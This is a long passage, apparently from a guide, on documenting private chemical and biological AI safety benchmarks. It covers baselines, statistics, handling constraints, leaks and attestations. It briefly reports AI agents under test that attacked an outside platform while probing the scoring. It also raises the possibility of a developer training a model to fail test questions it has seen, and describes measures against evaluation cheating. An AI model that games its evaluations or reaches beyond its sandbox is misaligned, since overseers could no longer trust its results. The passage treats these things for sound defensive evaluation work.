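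Neither baseline shows what AI adds to the help people can already find. To measure that, the evaluator needs a control group of people who resemble the attacker and have internet access but no AI, and a second group who attempt the same task with AI. Keeping AI away from the control group is becoming harder because search engines now include it and more online text is AI-generated. McCaslin and colleagues mention restricting the group to "2023 level online resources" as one approach. An "internet only" baseline should therefore come with a date and a list of what the evaluator blocked.

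Earlier models are the cheapest baseline, and they can help a developer show that a small model adds little to what the public can already use. Under STREAM, developers whose models aren't at the frontier can compare them with a stronger model. The danger is that each model looks acceptable next to the last one while the absolute level keeps rising, which McCaslin and colleagues call ratcheting. If four successive releases each gain five points, the total gain is 20 points, even though no single release looks unusual.

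STREAM requires builders without a human baseline to explain why and to offer another way to interpret the score. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal limits, danger to participants and tasks on which earlier models already far exceed experts. In one sample answer, export controls would have delayed the study by 6 to 12 months, so a panel of eight biosecurity experts agreed on which scores would be concerning. Such a panel gives readers a reference point, but one based on opinion, and builders must also state the main uncertainties to get full credit.

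### Describing the people who took the test

The table lists the details STREAM asks for, with entries for the invented expert baseline. McCaslin and colleagues refer evaluators to Wei and colleagues (2025) for guidance on running baseline studies.

| Detail | Why readers need it | Expert baseline (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | "Expert" can mean almost anything | Biologists with doctorates and at least three years of recent laboratory work |
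| Recruitment | People from one research group may share the same gaps | Advertisements at nine universities. None of the experts knew the question writers |
| Number | A small group gives an uncertain average | 24 |
| Pay | Unmotivated people score too low | $120 an hour, plus $150 for a score above 50% |
| Time | People may have had to rush | Up to eight hours. Experts spent about four minutes on a typical question |
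| Tools | Access to references raises scores | Internet search and reference books, with AI tools blocked |
| Differences from the model's test | The two scores may not be comparable | Experts could return to earlier questions. The model answered each question separately and had no internet access |

The builders would give the same details for the novices. Any sign that participants made little effort or broke the rules also belongs here.

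A badly run baseline can mislead in either direction. If the experts were bored or short of time, their average will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. An average that is too high is worse for safety, because a more capable model can score below it and appear harmless. Builders will get this result if they recruit graduate students as "novices". McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a company's own employees may be more technically skilled than the attackers they stand in for.

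### What a control group showed in a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial whose results would be interpreted differently without its control group. Righetti, a senior author, had argued for trials of this kind in 2024.

The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. Everyone received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

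All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups, so the training couldn't favour one group. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without active safety classifiers. Staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). Without the internet-only group, a reader could easily have concluded that AI had enabled four novices to do advanced laboratory work.

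A control group is just as important when many people succeed. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The 68.8% would sound more alarming if it were reported alone.

Comparing the models with experts on a written test would have given a different impression. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their performance on biology benchmarks, and note that leading models outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting and biological knowledge. But the novices often struggled to get accurate help, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

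The trial leaves open whether language models made a difference. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about three-quarters to more than a doubling. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

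Some other results favour the group with language models. At 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, a larger share of that group completed the stage. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

The setting also differed from a real attack. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Newer models or more practised users might do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst case. They also disclose that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

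### Conditions that change a model's score

The same model can score very differently depending on how the evaluator runs the test. A datasheet should therefore define standard test conditions, and each score report should list any departures from them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that developers reported many details of their test conditions inconsistently in three reports from spring 2025.

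**Model version.** Companies often test a model before they have finished training it. Under STREAM, the report must state whether the tested version is the one the company released. If it isn't, the report must also estimate how the two versions differ in ability to earn full credit, though a short description is enough.

Active safeguards can make a model refuse test questions. A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer, so the score can understate the model's capability. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 90 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 47% on the whole test but 60% on the questions it attempted. The report should give the number of refusals and describe any attempts to get around them.

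**Tools and computing limits.** Web search, software that helps the model plan its work, and longer time limits can all raise a score. In a sample table by McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra software, and 63.7% when the evaluator also raises the limits and takes the best of five answers. The last step changes two conditions at once, so readers can't tell how much each one raised the score. A separate row for each change would be more informative.

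Evaluators can often also choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that greater reasoning effort improved some models' results on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents.

**Number of attempts.** ISED distinguishes a test with a single trial from one that imitates a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways. A determined attacker may realistically make several attempts, but allowing them can make a multiple-choice score meaningless. A model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of answering a four-option question correctly at least once in five independent attempts. If the evaluator uses the answer key to pick the best attempt, the model also gets credit for answers that a novice might not recognise as correct.

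**Elicitation effort.** Both software faults and weak prompts can lower a score. In another sample answer from McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluators try their methods on a subset of questions, read the transcripts for failures caused by the test set-up, and revise the methods before the full run. A report can describe these checks without revealing a jailbreak.

STREAM also asks developers to report major variations in test conditions, or to explain why they tried none. Otherwise a developer could run the test in several ways and publish only the most convenient result.

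### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test every model before and after adding safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what someone might get from the model by jailbreaking, retraining or stealing it, and testing with them shows whether the protection works. If a company reports only a low score with safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it.

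They illustrated this with four models from 2024. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's ability from WMDP chemistry questions, which are mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the questions, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they scored only 55% and 45% on the questions, so a reader with only the compliance rates would not know that o1 would be more dangerous than either of them if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues describe the risk thresholds in this exercise as arbitrary, and the exercise isn't a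 formal assessment of the four models.

One objection to publishing results both with and without safeguards is that attackers could use a high score without safeguards to identify a model worth attacking. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers offer a compromise, which is to report a general risk level before and after safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would accept, at minimum, a statement of whether the model exceeded a preset threshold. They also want government institutes to be able to test the version without safeguards. For an open-weight model, that version matters most, because users can often remove the safeguards themselves.

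A version without safeguards doesn't always show the model's full ability. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing may also make it less capable. An evaluator with both results should base claims about ability on the higher one.

### Calculating the uncertainty

On the invented test, the model answers 54 of the 90 routine questions correctly, or 60%. The Wilson formula used for the rule-out threshold gives a 95% confidence interval of 49.7% to 69.5%.

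The interval for the experts' average depends on how much their scores vary. With 24 experts, a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 12 points, it is:

40 ± 2.07 × 12 ÷ √24 = 40 ± 5.1

The interval for the experts' average therefore runs from about 35% to 45%. The multiplier is 2.07 instead of 1.96 because the sample is small. With only six experts and the same spread of scores, the interval would run from 27% to 53% and would overlap the model's.

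The standard deviation measures how much individual experts' scores vary, while the interval shows the uncertainty in their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one expert in 20 would score 60% or higher, so perhaps one of the 24 did as well as the model.

The model leads the average expert by 20 points. If the two sources of error are independent, the interval for this lead is about 9 to 31 points. This is approximate because the model and the experts answered the same questions. The builders could get a more accurate interval by comparing the model with the experts on each question and averaging the differences.

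The score report could then state: "On written troubleshooting questions of this kind, the model scored higher than the average expert in our baseline. The experts had internet access and the model did not. This result does not rule out troubleshooting ability at the novice level."

The result doesn't show that the model is better than the best experts, or that a novice using the model could fix a failed procedure. The laboratory trial is a good reason to be careful about inferring the latter. Leaked questions could also have raised the score, which is why the builders keep a held-out set.

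A shorter test would support even weaker conclusions. Suppose a model answers 24 of 33 questions correctly on another invented test. Its score is 73%, but the interval runs from about 56% to 85%. If experts averaged 65% on that test, the evaluator couldn't say whether the model was better or worse than the experts. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many questions.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula for the 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages from large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested the formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests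 were also unreliable.

For 54 correct answers out of 90, the simple formula gives nearly the same interval as Wilson's, but it fails badly when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 0 of 30 questions right, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the model would never get a similar question right. Wilson's interval goes up to 11%. The simple formula's error is serious in a safety test because developers use low scores to reassure people. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which is also easy to calculate.

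### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

The interval from 50% to 70% is for accuracy on troubleshooting questions of this kind, including ones the builders never wrote. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test.

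If the model gives the same answers every time it takes the invented test, its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no uncertainty. However many times the test is run, its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, because the builders might have happened to write questions that were unusually easy or hard for it.

The distinction can change whether one model appears better than another. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A developer could therefore claim a clear lead on the test without evidence of a lead on similar questions.

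Claims about safety usually concern generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the larger group of questions the test represents, because an attacker's problems won't be the ones in the test. The builders should state whether their interval describes generalized accuracy or accuracy on the test items alone, and what the larger group is. For example, if they kept only questions that earlier models got wrong, the results apply to a much narrower group than "laboratory troubleshooting".

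Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. Across 22 language models and three benchmarks, it gave more precise estimates of generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but they answered repeated questions more consistently on the set that used simple tables than on the set about logical fallacies. This could matter in a threat model where the attacker can keep asking. Asking again may help if the model sometimes gets each question right, but not if it always fails the same questions. The evaluator of a private test can run this analysis and publish the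 result without releasing any items.

### Explaining the conclusion

A developer also has to explain how the results affected its decisions. Under STREAM, it must state its conclusion about risk and, for full credit, how much each test contributed to that conclusion.

The report must also state what evidence would have changed the conclusion. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer raises the risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is a score above the expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is an improvement of at least 30 percentage points when novices use the model. The developer shares these conditions with government institutes before testing.

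The developer then has to forecast how performance might improve over the next three to six months and, for an open-weight model, over the next 12 to 24 months as well. It must also disclose how much time staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed. In the sample answers, the team has two weeks, and three of its eight core members object to the conclusion. Most of this information has nothing to do with the content of the questions, so keeping the test private doesn't justify leaving it out.

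### Which results are safe to publish

For most tests, the evaluator can publish the total score, its interval, the number of runs, the number of refusals and the baseline statistics, because these reveal almost nothing about individual questions. The exception is a test that covers a single sensitive subject, because its total score shows how capable the model is in that subject.

Breakdowns need more care. If the builders of the invented test held out a quarter of each topic, the smallest topic has 15 routine questions, and a model that got 9 right would have an interval from about 36% to 80%. Publishing this result would do little damage because the topic names are harmless, but readers would learn very little from it. A breakdown by step in the route to harm would be more useful to both reviewers and attackers, so it should go only to trusted reviewers.

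Per-question results can expose the answer key even if the evaluator removes the wording. A developer that hosts the model may have the questions and the model's answers in its logs, so learning which answers were right would give it the key to those questions. On a four-option question, three different wrong answers also identify the correct one. The developer could then train its next model on the questions. An evaluator should therefore give per-question results to reviewers who have no access to those logs, and give the developer only totals.

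Totals can also reveal correct answers if the developer can have the test scored as often as it likes. It could change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises. Limiting the number of scored runs prevents most of this. Rounding scores to the nearest five points also helps, since one answer out of 90 changes the score by only 1.1 points. Readers lose little from the rounding when the interval is 20 points wide.

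Any file of per-question results should omit each question's topic and difficulty, because readers could otherwise pick out the hard questions on a sensitive subject that the model got right. The evaluator can also renumber the questions at random before each release. This keeps readers from combining several files to learn more about a question, but honest researchers then can't compare two models on the same question.

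## Setting and stating the handling constraints

The datasheet needs a separate field for handling constraints, which govern what happens to test questions that other people already have. Limiting what the evaluator publishes doesn't control this.

For ordinary datasets, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes asking about known attacks, malicious access and plans for security updates. For a private safety test, the field should also cover:

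- who owns and holds the items, and who may run them
- whether anyone outside gets the answers or scoring rules
- where the holders keep prompts, model outputs and scoring files, and for how long
- whether developers may train on any of this material
- what the builders will do after a leak
- when they will review or lift the restrictions

A handling constraint should be worded specifically enough for someone to notice if it is untrue. "We keep our data secure" is too vague to contradict, but if a datasheet says "only our staff run this test," a score reported by another laboratory would contradict it.

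In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked an outside platform. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, linked the attack to an effort to understand the scoring. The field should therefore cover the storage of answer keys, grading prompts and scoring software as well as the questions. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI, the NIST centre that drafted AI 800-2, recommends removing from the test environment any files that reveal solutions and preventing agents from editing anything used in scoring. CAISI now runs its own coding tests without internet access, and allows only approved sites and software installation in its cyber tests.

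*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* acknowledges that public details about security can also help an attacker. The builders can avoid this by publishing the rule, such as "the model under test can't reach the scoring files", without the technical set-up.

### Arrangements for access

The rules depend mainly on how the builders let other people use the test. The table compares five arrangements.

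| Arrangement | What it protects against | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with a canary string | Accidental training on the items | Very low, and anyone can check the test | Developers don't filter for the string, or copies lose it. Attackers can read everything |
| Access on application | Anonymous downloads | Vetting takes staff time and delays research | A recipient loses the files or passes them on |
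| Questions shared without answers | Training on the answer key | Recipients can't score their own runs or find errors in the key | A developer works out the answers or trains on similar questions |
| Testing only by the evaluator | Copies of the test in other hands | The evaluator has to run every model | Questions reach the developer's servers during the test |
| Test data held by a government body | Developers obtaining the data | Places are limited | Developers with bad results can stay away |

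Canary strings depend on developers cooperating. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, introduced them in 2022, and many later benchmarks included its string in their own. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong forum post, several models have reproduced BIG-bench's string, including GPT-4 and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This doesn't prove that the models trained on the tasks, because people have also put the string in blog posts about evaluation.

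The post reports that Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering out documents that contain canary strings, and argues that this method is weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagrees, because Google's method also catches copies without the string, but would prefer to use both. Canary strings have a clear advantage for private tests, because a developer can't search its training data for questions it has never seen.

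The builders of a private test could put two strings in the test files. They would print one in the datasheet, so that developers can filter out files that contain it, and keep the other secret. If a model reproduced the secret string, its training data would almost certainly have included the test files. If it didn't, the builders would learn little, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

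Requiring people to apply for access at least gives the builders a record of who has the files. CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* is a form for requesting a collection of papers that researchers use to test methods of removing hazardous knowledge from models. Applicants list their affiliations and every collaborator who may see the papers, and agree not to pass them to anyone else without permission.

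Vetting can become slow and arbitrary. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe committees at the US National Institutes of Health that decide who may use human genetic data. Their decisions can take months and are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed response times and a neutral body to hear appeals. Test builders could adopt both by publishing a deadline for decisions and naming someone outside the team who can reconsider a refusal.

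The builders lose control of a file once they send it. Watermarks can help them trace a leak, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hiding a unique identifier in each copy of a dataset. With a written test, the builders could vary the wording of a few questions for each recipient. The changes would have to be small enough not to affect the difficulty, and a recipient could remove them by rewriting the questions.

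### Sharing questions without answers

The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, shows why a datasheet must distinguish withholding a question from withholding its answer. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has access to the solutions, except those in a holdout set. For that set, which it was still finalising, Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI 50 problem statements without the solutions. It argued that this would allow independent tests using solutions no developer had.

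Epoch AI had earlier described the holdout set as "unseen-by-OpenAI" in a reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objects that OpenAI would still see the problems, and that a convincing test would use problems nobody at the company had seen. A company with the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or train its model on similar problems. A datasheet should call such a set "questions shared, answers withheld" rather than "held-out".

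In the same reply, Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't use the problems in training. Outsiders can't check the terms of a verbal agreement, and the two sides may remember them differently. The datasheet should state whether a written contract bans training on the items. It should also state whether the ban covers model outputs and new questions based on the items, since a developer could otherwise train its model for the test without breaking the ban.

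Ownership can also limit who sees the test items. Epoch AI can test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. A company whose models are being tested can therefore decide which outsiders examine the test.

Withholding answers gives some protection against misuse, because the answer is often the part an attacker needs. It protects multiple-choice tests much less, because the correct answer is already among the options. Withholding answers also makes cheating harder to spot. CAISI found that AI tools for reviewing transcripts detected shortcuts better when they had the intended solutions. CAISI suggests sharing solution files only on request, which keeps them away from web scrapers but available to reviewers.

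### SecureBio's practices

According to its published practices, SecureBio runs its private tests itself and gives developers only summary statistics, without solutions or scoring information. It regularly compares models' scores on its held-out sets with their scores on the other items. It also adds canary strings and looks for tasks that have leaked publicly. Its terms forbid companies to train on any part of the tests, and it can change or refuse an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate.

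These rules are stronger together than any one is alone. A developer could accidentally break the ban on training, for example by adding old server logs to a training set. The comparison with held-out items might then reveal the mistake, and the developer would have had less to train on without the solutions.

SecureBio says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a company violates its contract. Evaluators who hold hazardous items should aim for this, because no penalty can make people forget what they have read. But SecureBio doesn't explain how its procedures achieve this, so readers can't check the claim.

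This arrangement is weakest when evaluators test through a developer's own servers, because even held-out items can end up in the developer's logs. SecureBio's list of practices doesn't limit how long developers may keep prompts and outputs. A datasheet should state a limit and whether the developer confirms the deletion in writing. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own machines to keep items out of the developer's logs. For other models, they could hold some held-out items in reserve and use them only when they suspect a leak.

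Running every test is also expensive for the evaluator. SecureBio asks some companies to pay the cost of an assessment, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers also can't rerun the test whenever they want to see how a model is changing during training.

SecureBio has said its reports will state whether each test is private, shared with collaborators or public. It also promises a time-stamped record of changes to its practices. Both belong in a datasheet, because a score from a year ago is hard to interpret if the access rules have changed since.

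### NIST's blind tests

A government body can hold test data on behalf of many builders. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. The *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an original dataset and a task, and NIST measures leading models on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

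This arrangement suits builders who have good questions but no secure computers or staff to run tests. It also separates the people who hold the data from the companies that want high scores. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret. That may be enough for harmless questions at risk of contamination, but the most dangerous biological items could need stronger protection.

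In its road map, NIST (2026) reports that AITE started with three tests and results from a single model, and that the initial phase will accept very few additions. The three tests concern quantum devices, human genome data and public safety images, so none of them measures a dangerous capability. NIST also warns that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

NIST publishes the results with the names of the models and the organisations that submitted them. This helps buyers and researchers, but it would be risky for a weapons-related test. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad score can choose not to take part.

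### Graded access

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels for newly created data about pathogens, with each level adding controls to those of the level below. These levels are separate from laboratory biosafety levels. They want to keep the most dangerous data from people who might use it to train AI models, while leaving the vast majority of biological data open.

| Level | Access | Examples of controls |
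|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed | Records of who used the data, limits on volume, alerts about unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Users with verified identities | Hardware security keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Approved uses | Work inside a secure environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Users screened in advance | Facial recognition, records of where the data came from |

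In the secure environments at the top two levels, researchers bring their software to the data and take away only results that the operators have checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. An evaluator could use the same approach to let another laboratory run a hazardous test without receiving a copy of it. Such environments are expensive, particularly if they run large AI models, and Bloomfield and colleagues want public funding so that small laboratories can afford them.

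The builders of a test could also add a few decoys, which are unscored questions whose listed answers are wrong. A model that keeps choosing those wrong answers has probably seen the answer key. The datasheet can disclose that the test contains decoys without giving their number.

Graded access lets the builders apply strict rules to a few dangerous questions without restricting the whole test. But biosecurity data levels measure only how much the data could help someone cause harm, not the risk of contamination. The builders therefore have to rate each group of items separately for hazard and contamination, and follow the stricter rule where the ratings conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues also describe their levels as preliminary, because researchers have little evidence about which types of data give models which abilities.

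### Comparing routine and held-out scores

In the invented example, the model answers 54 of the 90 routine questions correctly (60%) but only 12 of the 30 held-out questions (40%). The builders would expect a gap like this if the routine questions had leaked. The 95% interval for the difference is:

(0.60 − 0.40) ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 90 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 30) = 0.20 ± 0.20

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 40 points. The model may have gained nothing from a leak, or its score may be badly inflated. Even if a leak had raised the score by 20 points, an interval based on thirty held-out questions would exclude zero only about half the time.

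The 30 held-out questions may be harder by chance, even though the builders chose them at random within each topic. If the 24 experts also did worse on them, difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap. The builders could run a similar check with an older model that finished training before anyone wrote the questions.

Until they know more, the builders should qualify their claim that the model outscored the average expert. The model scored 40% on the held-out questions, the same as the experts' average, with an interval of about 25% to 58%. The safety conclusion doesn't change, because neither score is low enough to rule out novice-level troubleshooting ability.

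A leak of this kind makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the less harmful error. But a developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and could train its model to refuse or fail the questions it has seen. The model would then do worse on the routine questions than on the held-out ones. On a test of safeguards, training on the prompts could make a weak safeguard look strong. Evaluators should therefore investigate a large gap between routine and held-out scores in either direction.

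### How many items to hold out

ISED describes how much data to withhold as an open question, but the builders can calculate how much score inflation a given number of held-out questions would detect. With 90 routine questions, they would need about 100 held-out questions for an 80% chance of detecting inflation of 20 points. Detecting 10 points as reliably would require about 385 questions in each set. With 90 routine questions and only 30 held out, the inflation would have to be nearly 30 points to be detected that reliably.

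Dividing the existing 120 questions equally wouldn't help much, because the interval for a 20-point gap would still run from about 2 to 38 points. It would also shorten the routine test, which would lower the highest score that rules out the capability from 20% to 18%.

The better solution is to write more questions. Questions for *The WMDP Benchmark* cost at least $48 each. At that price, 70 more would cost about $3,400, although questions that need two expert reviewers would probably cost more. For comparison, the three NIST tasks have 641, 3,000 and 10,000 trials.

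Builders without the resources for this have some less demanding options. NIST points out that running each item more times makes estimates more precise, though this helps only if the model's answers vary from run to run. Builders could also write each held-out question to match a routine one, with the same reasoning but different details, and compare the scores pair by pair so that differences in difficulty matter less. But a developer that trained on imitations of the routine questions would probably do well on the matching held-out questions too, and the gap between the scores could disappear.

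For a small test, builders can reasonably start by holding out at least as many items as they use routinely. The datasheet should state the smallest score inflation that a held-out set of that size can reliably detect. Otherwise, a reader may take "we found no significant difference" as evidence that nothing leaked, when the set was too small to reveal a leak.

ISED thinks impartial third parties are well suited to keeping held-out data and running tests on it. A developer that built its own test could give the held-out items to a third party and delete its own copies, but its question writers would still remember some of them. The third party could write new held-out items itself, but it would have to show that they were about as difficult as the originals.

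### Leaks and review dates

The response to a leak depends on why the items were private. If the concern was contamination, the builders can retire the leaked questions, give the test a new version number and mark the scores of any models that might have been trained on those questions. If the items were hazardous, the builders should privately alert the people who can remove the copies or reduce the harm, and avoid a public notice that tells attackers where to look.

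The datasheet can still include a short record of past leaks, with the year, the number of items and the scores affected. This would answer the question about malicious access in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. Builders who don't record who opens the files should say so, because they could miss a leak, which makes "no known leaks" weak evidence that none occurred.

Restrictions also need a review date. Bloomfield and colleagues want regular reviews, and would lift the controls on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing would then help public health. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes one of them, Jassi Pannu, saying that legitimate researchers should have access, but not through anonymous, untraceable downloads. A review of a hazardous test might likewise widen access for named researchers without making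 the items public.

The builders should also review the rules when they retire the test, when items leak or when someone else publishes similar material. They may have to relax the rules or tighten them. They might need to tighten them if, for example, the company that holds the items gets a new owner that also owns an AI developer.

### The field for the invented example

The table gives the handling constraints for the invented benchmark.

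| Part | Public wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Holder | We own all 120 questions and hold the only complete copy. |
| Who may run the test | Only our staff. Developers can request a run and will get a decision within 30 days. An outside adviser hears appeals. |
| Answers | We don't share the answer key or results for individual questions with developers. |
| Held-out questions | We use these 30 questions only with models running on machines we control. They can reliably detect only an inflation of nearly 30 points. We plan to add 70 more. |
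| Storage | We keep questions, outputs and scoring files for three years, on systems the model under test can't reach. Developers delete their logs of our tests within 30 days and confirm this in writing. |
| Training | Our contracts forbid training on the questions, on the model's answers or on new questions based on them. |
| Canary strings | Every file contains a public string for filtering and a secret one for detecting leaks. |
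| Leaks | No confirmed leaks. In one run, a model scored 20 points lower on the held-out questions. We are investigating and have marked the score as uncertain. |
| Review | We review these rules every year, and after any suspected leak. |

Held-out questions must stay on the builders' own machines, which limits the models the builders can check for leaks. They can run an open-weight model there, but a company with a closed model would have to install a copy, and many would refuse. The builders would then have to either publish the routine score without a leak check or send some of the held-out questions to the company's servers. The score report should state which they did, and the builders should remove any question they sent from the held-out set.

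## Letting others check what is withheld

Only the team that built the invented benchmark can see its 120 questions, its answer key and the full threat model. A developer's score report may leave out more, such as the elicitation methods. Readers have to take a lot on trust, but the team can explain what is missing and ask someone else to check it.

### Redaction notes

Writers should at least put a redaction note wherever something is missing. The note should state what kind of information was removed, why, who made the decision, and whether the missing part affects the conclusion. If a field contains only the word "withheld", a reader can't tell whether the team cut a minor detail or the most important result.

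The note for the invented benchmark's threat field could read: "We removed about four pages that match groups of questions to steps in the route to harm, because they could help someone plan an attack. Our safety lead made the decision and an outside biologist agreed. The pages don't change how we interpret a score, but readers would need them to judge whether the questions cover the most important steps. We will review this decision in a year."

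Teams may find it hard to judge fairly whether a redaction affects the conclusion, because they usually wrote the conclusion. They could give the redacted document to a colleague who hasn't seen the withheld parts and ask what the score shows. If the colleague's answer differs from the team's, the redaction matters, and the note should explain how.

Who decides what to withhold matters most when a developer dislikes a result. SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and identify confidential business information, but forbids them to redact poor results. When disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that the developer can't present the findings out of context.

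SecureBio's rules expand on AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio helped write the standard as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to SecureBio, it covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over its own analysis, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

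SecureBio also says in the public report when a developer has given it too little access to assess some aspect of a model. A datasheet's reviewers should do the same, since readers may otherwise assume that the reviewers saw everything.

### A sample attestation

Unlike a redaction note, which comes from the people who withheld the information, an attestation under STREAM comes from an independent party that has seen it, such as a government AI safety institute. McCaslin and colleagues identify the criteria most likely to require an attestation, but they let developers use one for any detail that the developers reasonably believe would be against the public interest to publish.

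That flexibility is sensible, because nobody can list every hazard in advance. But it also lets a developer withhold a lot of evidence from the public, so the attestation has to be informative. Readers would learn almost nothing from "Independent experts have reviewed our methods." The table shows a fuller attestation for the invented benchmark and the model that answered 54 of the 90 routine questions correctly.

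| Part | Public wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two microbiologists and a statistician from a university. The builders chose us and paid us a fixed fee before we reported. One of us worked with a question writer until four years ago. |
| Material received | All 120 questions, the answer key, the full threat model and the model's answers to the 90 routine questions. We had eight working days at the builders' office and kept no copies. |
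| Checks | We answered the 18 hardest routine questions before looking at the key. We compared all the questions with the threat model and recalculated the model's score. |
| Findings | We disagreed with the key on one question, which could change the score by one at most. The public threat field is accurate. Some steps in the full threat model have no questions. |
| Not checked | The rest of the answer key, the conduct of the expert and novice baselines, possible leaks, and whether better prompting would raise the score. |
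| Opinion | Nothing in the withheld material contradicts the builders' conclusion that this score does not rule out novice-level troubleshooting ability. |
| Valid for | Version 1.0 of the test and this run of the model. |

Listing what the reviewers didn't check may embarrass the builders, but it keeps readers from relying on the attestation for more than it covers. For example, a developer that wanted to cite the reviewers in support of its elicitation would have to commission another review.

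### Receiving material and verifying it

An attestation should also state exactly what the reviewer did. A reviewer who "received" the answer key may never have opened it, and one who "reviewed" it may have read it without trying any of the questions.

| What the reviewer did | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Received the files | The files existed on that date |
| Read them | They match the public description |
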